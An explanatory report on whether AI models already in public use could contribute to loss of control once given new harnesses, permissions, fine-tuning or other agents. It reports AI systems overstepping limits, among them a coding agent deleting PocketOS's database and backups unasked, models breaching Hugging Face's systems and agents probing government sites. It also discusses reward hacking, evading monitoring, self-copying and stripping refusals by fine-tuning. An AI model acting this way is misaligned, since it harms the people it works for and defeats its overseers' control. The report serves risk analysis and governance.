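# Do AI models already in public use pose a loss-of-control risk when combined or reconfigured?

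## What counts as a deployed model, and what losing control of one means

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In severe cases, they cannot regain control at all, or can do so only by accepting extreme harm or expense. Much of the writing on the subject concerns future systems far more advanced than today's, but this report covers models the public already uses. Their developers have finished training them, but other people still give them tools, run many copies of them, connect them to other models, train them further and remove their safeguards. Researchers dispute whether a model that seemed safe at release could contribute to a loss of control after such changes.

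The answer affects where precautions should go. If public models add little risk and the danger comes almost entirely from new training runs, governments and companies can concentrate on those runs and on tests before release. If release is the irreversible step, the decision to release deserves the closest scrutiny. If much of the risk depends on what people build around a model afterwards, then much of the responsibility lies with the software firms and customers who connect it to other systems, and a test before release covers only the arrangements that the testers happened to try. The testing incidents of summer 2026, which involved models already on public offer, gave the question some urgency.

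### From weights to a running agent

Training a model produces weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network affects the next and so determine how the model responds to an input. The weights do nothing on their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system that people use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

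An agent pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. To make a model work this way, software called scaffolding or a harness runs it in a loop. The harness gives the model a task and some context. The model responds with text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to search the web or run a command on a computer. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the agent stops to ask its user something.

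Writers draw the boundaries of the harness differently. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* treats the tools and the environment as separate components, with the environment being the place where the agent runs and the files and systems it can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also separates the environment from the harness. These differences matter little here, because people can choose or change all these components after training. "Configuration" is a convenient word for all of them: instructions, scaffolding, permissions, safeguards, any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and any other models working alongside.

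Suppose a small company's booking page stops working. An employee pastes the error message into a chatbot, which suggests a command that would delete a storage area and rebuild it. Nothing happens unless the employee runs the command, and a careful employee might not. Now suppose the company uses the same model in a coding agent with access to its servers. The model produces the same command, and the agent's harness runs it. The model's weights and output are the same in both cases, but in the second case nobody reviews the command before it runs.

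Permissions determine which actions an agent can take without a person's approval. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each type of action to run always, to run only after approval, or not to run at all. An agent might be free to read a calendar, for example, but have to ask before sending an invitation. Safeguards exist in several places. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, so that protection is in the weights. The company hosting the model can add filters and monitoring, and the business running the agent can limit its access. A customer who switches off an approval step therefore leaves the refusal training in place but may still remove the protection that mattered for the task.

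Anthropic observes that most policy discussion centres on the model, although an agent's behaviour depends on all four components. Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in spreading the responsibility, but the engineering point still holds. An agent on a laptop inside a corporate network can reach different data from the same agent on somebody's phone, and the stakes are different too.

### Hosted and open-weight models

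A model counts as deployed once the public can use it, either through a company's service or by downloading the model's weights. This excludes models that a company runs only for its own staff, though they carry risks of their own.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can monitor requests, tighten a filter, send a correction to every user at once, or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this reliably with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But copies remain on private machines, and anyone who has one can post it again. Developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Safeguards are also much easier to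 remove, because a user with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

Some cases fall between hosted and open-weight models. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets outsiders adjust a hosted model without holding its weights. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, it would in effect become an open-weight model, without any precautions a deliberate release might have included. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. They also estimate that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

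A developer that hosts its model has limited control over the agents that run on it. The developer can change or withdraw the model, but it does not choose which servers a customer connects, or what the customer's other software lets an agent do there. Withdrawing the model to stop one bad arrangement takes it away from every customer.

### Degrees of lost control

Official definitions of losing control differ on how serious the failure must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies hazard analysis from safety engineering to AI, quotes this alongside the *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining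 control". On a literal reading, an agent that cheats on a test meets the first definition, because its user could not reliably direct it, but it falls far short of the second. Both definitions describe active loss of control, which is the kind at issue in the dispute over public models. In what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose their own authority.

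Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to settle the matter by looking at what people describe when they write about loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system and halting whatever process it has set off. Three degrees came out of this:

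- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted the figure for inflation. Their scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 at zero to $550 trillion at 100:

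score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Eight of the twelve scenarios fell in the bounded range and four, all extinctions, fell in the strict range. Because none scored below the threshold of 62, Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" should not cover small events, and they reserve it for these upper two degrees.

That inference is weaker than it looks, since people who write scenarios seldom bother with small ones. Lacking better data, Stix and colleagues also used the same economic estimate for persistence as for severity, so their chart cannot distinguish an expensive accident that ends in a minute from a cheap one that nobody can stop. They think severity and persistence are closely correlated in the scenarios they plotted, and they may be right, but the distinction matters a good deal for public models. An agent that kept copying itself onto new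 machines would be worrying even if it did little economic damage. The degrees are useful as a vocabulary, provided one judges severity and persistence separately.

In an accident on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes booking software for car-rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's public model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, puts the outage at 30 hours. Jeremy Crane, the firm's founder, at first reported that three months of reservations were gone. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the cloud provider,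 Railway, later recovered the more recent data.

This was a deviation. The harm was serious for the firm and its customers but very small on a national scale; even a loss of $10 million would score only about 47. Persistence was also low because, as far as Information Age's account shows, nobody had to struggle to regain control of the agent afterwards. Stix and colleagues class two earlier accidents as deviations. In one, an AI coding system wiped a database after being told to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

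Such accidents may still be informative, and Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations could be early warnings of something worse. But an agent that does one destructive thing is still far from being a system that people cannot stop. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, similarly distinguishes loss of control from the single unsanctioned acts that researchers observe in controlled tests.

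### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues say a severe loss of control requires three conditions at once. First, the system must have sufficient capabilities, including the ability to carry out long plans without help, deceive, recognise when it is being tested, evade monitoring and keep copies of itself running. Experts do not agree on the exact combination or level. Second, it must have a propensity to use those capabilities against human control. Third, people must have put it in an environment that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a customer-service chatbot with no access to cloud computing cannot copy itself to rented servers, whatever its abilities or inclinations.

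Configuration changes the environment most plainly, because the environment consists entirely of configuration. A customer can grant an agent access to a payment system in an afternoon and revoke it just as quickly. After the PocketOS accident, Railway changed its own interface, without any change to a model's weights, and one of its engineers said the same thing could not happen again.

The position is less clear for capability, which Stix and colleagues define as what a system can do under ideal conditions and with ample resources. On that definition, tools and access do not increase a system's capability, but they affect how much of it the system can use. A model that cannot send email, for example, cannot use whatever skill it has at writing persuasive emails to strangers. It is debatable whether scaffolding adds capability or only brings out what was already there, but either way, a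 test of the bare model may understate what the finished system can do. When several models work together, the relevant capability is that of the group, which nobody can determine from any one model's weights.

Stix and colleagues define propensity as what an AI system tends to do in real use, under real instructions and safety mechanisms. They list it, with capability, among the factors intrinsic to the system, but they count some kinds of prompt as part of the system. Training therefore doesn't settle propensity for good, because someone can change it by rewriting the instructions, without altering the weights. How much it changes in practice is an empirical question.

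Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it changes a model's weights, although it does so in a copy and leaves the released file intact. It makes sense to treat it as configuration when it starts from a public model and is done after release, often by people the developer has never met. Still, someone who believes that danger comes from training could fairly reply that heavy fine-tuning is training, and that a dangerous result from it supports their view.

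### Misuse, and the meaning of added risk

Loss of control differs from deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, and treat malicious use as a separate category. A criminal who sends an agent to break into a company's network controls the agent, so this is misuse. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, is similar because the attacker may well have gained the control that the user lost.

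Misuse and loss of control overlap when someone deliberately sets an AI system to undermine human control. They might do this out of malice, because they believe AI systems should be freer, or because they are emotionally attached to one. This begins as misuse and becomes loss of control when nobody, including the person who started it, can stop the system. How easily people can remove safeguards from open-weight models is therefore direct evidence about misuse but only indirect evidence about loss of control, which requires further steps.

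Much of the argument over public models also depends on what counts as added risk. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which deploying or releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Taken literally, this definition gives a model that is already public a marginal risk of zero, however large its total risk, because the model is now part of the baseline. The more useful quantity is the marginal risk of a change, such as a new harness, wider permissions, or a copy without safeguards.

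Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten successive changes raised the risk by 10%, no single step would look alarming, but the risk would end at about 2.6 times its starting level. Bengio and colleagues make this point about successive releases of open-weight models. It applies equally to a firm that grants its agents one more permission every month.

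## The argument that models already in public use add little risk

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pausing training but not product work is reasonable if the danger comes from models still in training and the models already on sale add little to it. Risk analysts, companies and campaigners have each defended parts of this view, but apparently nobody has published the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction, and some people who support one of its premises would reject its conclusion.

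1. People have used the model heavily for a long time, so they know how it behaves.
2. Testers know what the model can do, and it cannot do enough to bring about a severe loss of control.
3. The developer has added safeguards.
4. The model is already available, so further use of it adds little to the risk that exists anyway.
5. New capabilities and unknown dispositions arise in training, and this model's training is over.

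The conclusion is that models already in public use contribute little to the risk of losing control, so precautions belong with new training runs.

### Who holds the premises

The most developed argument is that public models are too weak. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared the language models of the time with seven characteristics that earlier theorists thought an AI system might need to take over the world. Six are abilities: increasing its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing new technology, and doing economic work that strengthens its position against humans. The seventh is having goals that would lead to catastrophe if pursued. Baum's simplified formula multiplies a probability that depends on the six abilities by one that depends on the goals, so the risk is small if either is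 small. The models appeared to "fall well short" of what a takeover might need, and Baum thought more aggressive regulation might be unwarranted unless warning signs emerged.

That judgement dates from July 2024. By mid-2026, Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported, Anthropic was saying that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code and proposed research directions. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, several OpenAI models had also breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anyone who relies on Baum's conclusion today would have to repeat the comparison, although neither report shows that a public model could take over anything. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues more broadly that AI firms are not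 very close to building a system that could threaten humanity. If so, the models they have already released cannot do so either. The article acknowledges that its view goes against the industry consensus.

The developers vouch for their own safeguards. OpenAI describes monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment work to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to limit what a system can reach. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most capable models would not require a pause, provided that the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. OpenAI admitted that it had not previously monitored every run in which a model used tools.

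The larger difficulty is that monitoring and security measures, unlike refusal training, do not come with the weights, and they cost money. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. A firm running a downloaded model may decide not to pay for that, so for open-weight models the premise describes what the developer did, which is little evidence of how the copy in use is protected.

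The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the premise about availability most clearly. It says that an open-weight model adds only "minimal" risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply from other sources.

The premise about training has the most supporters. OpenAI writes that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic traced the misbehaviour of summer 2026 partly to their reinforcement learning environments. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it may learn to cheat to get it. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier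 development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further and aims to stop anyone from building systems capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. It distinguishes this danger from lesser harms that humanity could probably survive.

There is good evidence that training produces unexpected dispositions, but this supports the argument less than it seems to, because a model keeps those dispositions after release. If reinforcement learning has taught a model to cheat for reward, the released model still has that habit. Models already in public use came out of a similar training process to new ones, but people have had longer to notice an older model's habits. The premise about training therefore depends heavily on the record of use.

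Yet no one appears to clearly advocate the premise about that record. It is at most implicit in proposals that draw a line at the best model of the day. Baum cites two from 2023: an open letter that called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced language model, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's position that anything more advanced than GPT-4 posed an unacceptable risk of takeover. Neither applied to GPT-4 itself, though their supporters need not have believed that experience had proved it safe. Baum did not believe it had, writing that existing models had not caused a takeover "but perhaps they still could" and that studying a model's answers gives limited insight into its goals.

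### What a clean record can show

Long use without a disaster is still evidence, and a piece of elementary statistics called the rule of three gives its strength. Suppose that every use of a model carries the same small chance, p, of a severe event, and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses all pass without an event is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression for the record's probability equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

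For a model with a billion uses and no severe event, the upper bound is therefore 3 in a billion per use. At that rate, ten billion further uses would produce 30 severe events on average. The true rate could be much lower. If it were one in ten billion, thirty times below the bound, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no severe event in the first billion uses, but still a 63% chance of at least one in the next ten billion. A record like this is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, which matters because the aim is to avoid even one severe loss of control.

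The calculation also assumes that people would notice an event if it happened. This is reasonable for a catastrophe but less so for its early stages, such as an agent leaving a hidden copy of itself on a server. If people notice only one such event in ten, the bound rises tenfold, and ten billion further uses could include as many as 300 such events. The assumption that uses are independent is also doubtful. All copies of a model have the same weights, so an instruction that triggers a flaw in one copy will probably trigger it in the others. And a million nearly identical requests for homework help provide little more evidence than a few thousand would.

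The most serious problem arises when later uses differ in kind from earlier ones. Suppose that one in a thousand of a model's first billion uses was an agent with access to servers, and the rest were chats that could do no severe harm. Suppose also that each agent run had a 2 in a million chance of causing a severe event. The million agent runs would be expected to produce two severe events, but there would be a 14% chance of none, so a clean record would not be surprising. If agents then made up half of the next ten billion uses, the expected number of severe events would be 10,000, whereas an analyst who had pooled all the earlier uses would have put the upper limit at 30.

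For a configuration that nobody has run, n is zero and the rule gives no bound, so testers have to start counting again. A thousand trials of a new agent without an event would give a bound of 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 3,000 events a day at a million runs a day.

In the argument's favor, a new configuration still uses the same weights, so a model that has been honest in a billion chats may be more likely to be honest when it operates a server. But experiments are needed to measure how much of a good record carries over, because the number of past uses cannot show this. The record is also clean only for severe events. Less severe deviations, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, have already happened with public models in newer, agentic uses.

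### Adding little to what is already there

The premise about availability avoids these statistical problems because it requires only that the model's risk already exist, not that the model be safe. If a person can get the same help elsewhere today, refusing to provide it achieves nothing, and a regulator with limited time should spend it on something else. This is sensible advice for a single decision, and some company policies and laws use a version of it.

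The reasoning was easier to apply to deliberate misuse, where it began. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without any use of language models, which analysts estimate from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. They can do this for cyberattacks because criminals were attacking computers long before language models existed. The paper notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Without an AI system there is nothing to lose control of, so AI adds all of the risk.

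A model's use can also grow while its availability stays the same, which matters more for loss of control than for misuse. A criminal needs only one copy of a model, so a second may add little risk. Accidents become more likely as more agents run and as those agents gain access to more systems. A model that has been available for two years therefore poses a different risk when ten million firms have connected it to their servers than when ten have.

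Small risks can therefore add up to a large one. If 1,000 firms each connect a public model to an important system, and each connection independently carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe event per year, the chance of at least one severe event is about 1% per year. With 100,000 firms it is about 63%, even though each firm could truthfully report that its own marginal risk was negligible.

A small increase can also add to a risk that is already high. A rise from 5% to 5.1% is the same size as a rise from zero to 0.1%, but nobody should be content with a risk of 5.1%. The problem is worse when models are interchangeable. If ten open-weight models have the same abilities, withdrawing any one of them would barely reduce the risk, because its users would move to the other nine. Each model then has a marginal risk near zero, even though the risk from the group may be considerable, and every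 developer can use its competitors' models as the baseline.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a "slippery slope" toward accepting progressively more dangerous models. It rejects comparing a new frontier model with every other available model, because some of the widely distributed models in that comparison already lack sufficient safeguards and could cause significant harm themselves.

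The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts the logic of comparing a model with existing tools, but it limits what the comparison can prove. Most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically, so calling the added risk "minimal" is often a guess. A comparison made at release also cannot rule out later harm. The framework gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model built for extended reasoning. If such a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards), its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and fine-tuning by others can weaken its protections further. The framework recommends explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model after such changes.

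### The objection from reconfiguration

The five premises describe a model as people have run it so far, but the conclusion covers any way someone might run it in future. The conclusion therefore follows only if changes in configuration make little difference. Critics deny this, and their objection applies to every premise.

Years of public use have shown how a model behaves with the instructions and tools people happened to give it, and testers have measured its capabilities only in the harnesses they tried. The developer's safeguards protect only setups in which they are left on. A customer may later connect the model to something new, such as a bank account, a power-station login or forty other agents. Customers can also fine-tune the model after the developer has finished training it. A critic can therefore accept that a model has been safe in every configuration so far and still question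 whether that record is a good reason to expect the next one to be safe.

No test programme could cover every possible configuration. If an agent has 20 types of action, each with three possible permission settings, there are 3²⁰ possible arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, and rewriting the instructions or adding a second model creates more. Nearly all of these arrangements will differ in ways that do not matter, but testers cannot be sure in advance which differences do. Developers also have an obvious occasion to test a new model when they release it, but no similar occasion when a customer widens an agent's permissions.

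Critics can add that a system can be dangerous even if none of the models in it is remarkable. In one of the two types of takeover scenario that Baum draws from earlier research, people gradually entrust the economy and critical infrastructure to many interconnected AI systems, which provide real benefits at first. Eventually the systems together can keep running without human help, and people can no longer do without them. Baum offers this as an illustration, not a prediction, and it is closer to a passive loss of control than to an AI system breaking free. But it is a reason to doubt that examining models one at a time is enough to dismiss the risk.

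OpenAI's conduct lends the objection some support. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company suspended runs of its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This restricted what the models could do and reach, and was separate from the pause in training. The company had already considered frontier training runs and internal deployments its highest-risk work, because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Defenders of the original argument can point out that OpenAI considered this access dangerous in combination with *advanced* capabilities.

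They reply that people can reconfigure new models too, and that new models start from a higher level. Suppose a good harness improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A public model trained with 10²⁵ operations would then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The same harness would raise a successor trained with 10²⁶ operations to the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁶, so the successor would keep its tenfold lead. If severe loss of control requires some minimum level of capability, the newer model will reach it first. By the time an older model reaches that level, defenders may have stronger models. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models.

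This is a good reply to the claim that old models are *more* dangerous than new ones. It is less effective against the claim that old models are dangerous, because it compares the two risks without showing how large either is. An old model with the right tools and permissions could pose far more risk than people would accept, even if a new model posed more. The reply also assumes that a harness helps both models equally, which may not be true. A tool that makes up for poor memory or arithmetic may help the weaker model more.

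The ranking also depends on how often each model runs without supervision. A company can closely monitor its newest model for a while, but anyone with a copy of an older open-weight model can run it with no monitoring. If the old model runs unsupervised a thousand times as often as the new one, it could cause more accidents in total even if each run is much safer.

The argument is less convincing for the newest public models than for older, weaker ones. OpenAI described the models whose reinforcement learning it had paused as "intended for deployment". On the day a company releases such a model, it joins the class that supposedly adds little risk, although it is the most capable on the market and has no long record of public use.

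The two sides disagree mainly about how much reconfiguration adds to what a public model can do, and how far today's models are from the capabilities needed for a severe loss of control. If reconfiguration adds only modestly and today's models fall far short of those capabilities, the argument holds with minor changes. It fails if the gains are large or today's models are already close.

### Pauses that spare existing models

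Most proposals to halt AI development would stop training but let people keep the models they have. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a worldwide pause on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counts a model as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The group also wants an international agency to approve deployments and require tests for dangerous capabilities, so smaller models would not automatically be allowed.

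MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty sets the limits lower. The treaty would require monitoring of training that uses more than 10²² operations and ban training that uses more than 10²⁴. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. None of the fifteen articles in the summary requires anyone to withdraw those models. On this reading, people could keep using them, even though the treaty would ban training new models with a tenth as much compute.

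The draft restricts some kinds of reconfiguration. It prohibits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations. For a model that originally took 10²⁵, that is 1% of the original amount, enough for light fine-tuning but not for a thorough rebuilding. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, which are top-end AI chips, or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility, which would make it harder to run a very large number of copies unobserved. MIRI also proposes limits on research, because large training runs are "not the only source of rapid gains in AI capability". It mainly worries that better algorithms and hardware will make training cheaper. The draft does not separately mention scaffolding for existing models.

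Litigants in the United States have likewise focused on new models. In November 2026, a group of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the same suit as an attempt to bar further development of *products* like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The difference could matter because a company can substantially develop a product by giving an old model new tools. The same article reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

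The companies' voluntary pauses followed the same pattern. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan reports. OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

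A campaigner might leave existing models alone without believing they are harmless, simply because nobody knows how to recall them. MIRI observes that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes to control AI mainly through the chips that train it. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they cannot recover a file that thousands of people have copied. Taking existing models away would also be unpopular and expensive, because people depend on them.

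PauseAI comes closest to conceding the critics' point. In a passage on long-term policy, it writes that "some runtime innovations could drastically change what can be done with existing models". A runtime innovation is an improvement in how people run a model after training, so a pause on training would not prevent it. The group suggests banning the publication of such methods and enforcing the ban much as governments enforce bans on illegal pornography. That might slow the spread of new techniques, but it would not affect those that developers have already published or that a company keeps for its own products.

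## How much more a released model can do with tools, extra computing and fine-tuning

The dispute over public models depends heavily on how much people can add to a model's abilities after its developer has finished training it. Measurements since 2023 show large gains on long tasks in which an agent can check its own work, and often much smaller gains on other tasks.

### How the enhancements work

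On its own, a language model only continues a piece of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tools make up for things it does badly. For example, language models can be unreliable at long multiplication, and their training data contains nothing about later events. With a calculator or a search engine, the model only needs to call the tool at the right time and use the result correctly.

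A user can get more from a model by improving the prompt, for example by including a few solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step. Reasoning in steps helps because the model can build on intermediate results it has written down, much as people do with long division on paper.

Scaffolding organises many calls to the same model. LATS, an agent design from 2023, treats a programming problem as a tree of possible solutions. At each level, it prompts the model for five candidate continuations, tests the code and prompts the model to reflect on what went wrong. It scores the branches and extends the most promising ones, down to eight levels. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this takes about 80 times as much computing as prompting the model once (five candidates × eight levels × two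 calls per candidate).

A simpler method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has probability q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An agent that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the successful one. Software tests can do this for code. For questions with short answers, the program running the agent can submit the most common answer. Developers can also train a copy of the model to rate each candidate answer.

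Longer reasoning uses the extra computing within a single attempt, so the agent can explore, detect a mistake and go back. When the text outgrows the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once, the harness can replace the earlier steps with a summary so the agent can continue.

Fine-tuning can be supervised, where the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, or it can use reinforcement learning. Either method can teach a model to use a new tool or to stop refusing requests.

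### Compute-equivalent gain

A 10-point improvement in mathematics is hard to compare with a 10-point improvement in a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. They define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score, p, of a plain model whose developers used training compute C as efficiently as possible.
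2. Measure the score, p*, of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a plain model would need to score p*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

Suppose a model trained with compute C answers 40% of questions correctly on its own and 52% with a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need 5C of training compute to reach 52%, the search engine's gain is 5.

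Researchers rarely have a plain model of exactly the right size for this comparison, so they often assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. In one mathematics experiment, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 percentage points higher. Training the verifier by grading each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. Under that assumption, the change in training was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8.

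The measure can mislead, because a very high figure may mean only that more training does little for that benchmark. If 200 times the compute had raised the score by only 2 points, the formula would have given a gain of 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, for the same 8-point improvement. One estimate by Davidson and colleagues was 1.2 million, and they thought some of their figures of this kind were implausibly high.

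They applied the measure to fourteen enhancements from published research. Most gains were above 5, and many were above 20. The table gives six of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
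| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS agent | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier that chooses the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Same |
| InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Same |

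Cost matters as much as the size of the gains because it determines who can make these improvements. Few organisations could afford to train a leading model, but many could improve one for less than 1% of that price. A single user could also pay for 80 times the usual computing on one problem, though a company serving millions of people might not.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning fell sharply when they used data from a different set of models. They also suspected that several enhancements together would yield much less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, concluded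 that they could not use the data to forecast how fast such enhancements improve.

Developers have also trained some of the old techniques into the models themselves. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that training can move behaviour that a prompt or harness once supplied into the weights. For example, asking a 2026 reasoning model to think step by step probably adds little, because it already learned to do so in training.

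The idea behind the measure has held up better than the numbers. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained "student" models to reproduce what a smaller model did with a harness. Large enough students matched the harnessed model and eventually surpassed it, so in that setting extra size could replace the harness. But the comparison fails for the tasks that matter most for loss of control, which no model of any size can do without a harness. A model that cannot run commands on a server will not gain that ability through more training.

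### The same weights in different harnesses

Many studies now hold the weights fixed and change only the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares results on software-repair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33.6% of the tasks in one harness and 53.6% in another, a difference of 20 points. Upgrading the model to Claude Opus 4 within a single harness raised the score by 24 points, from 49.0% to 73.2%.

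Other comparisons found differences of similar size. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in one harness than in another, and that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when it moved from a public harness to its developer's own. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace that tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Starace found that the same model's score differed by up to 28 points depending on the harness. Starace had registered the design in advance, which makes selective reporting less likely.

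The survey found that a harness's complexity did not predict its success. In one test cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Someone who connects a public model to new software may therefore make it much more or much less capable, without being able to predict which.

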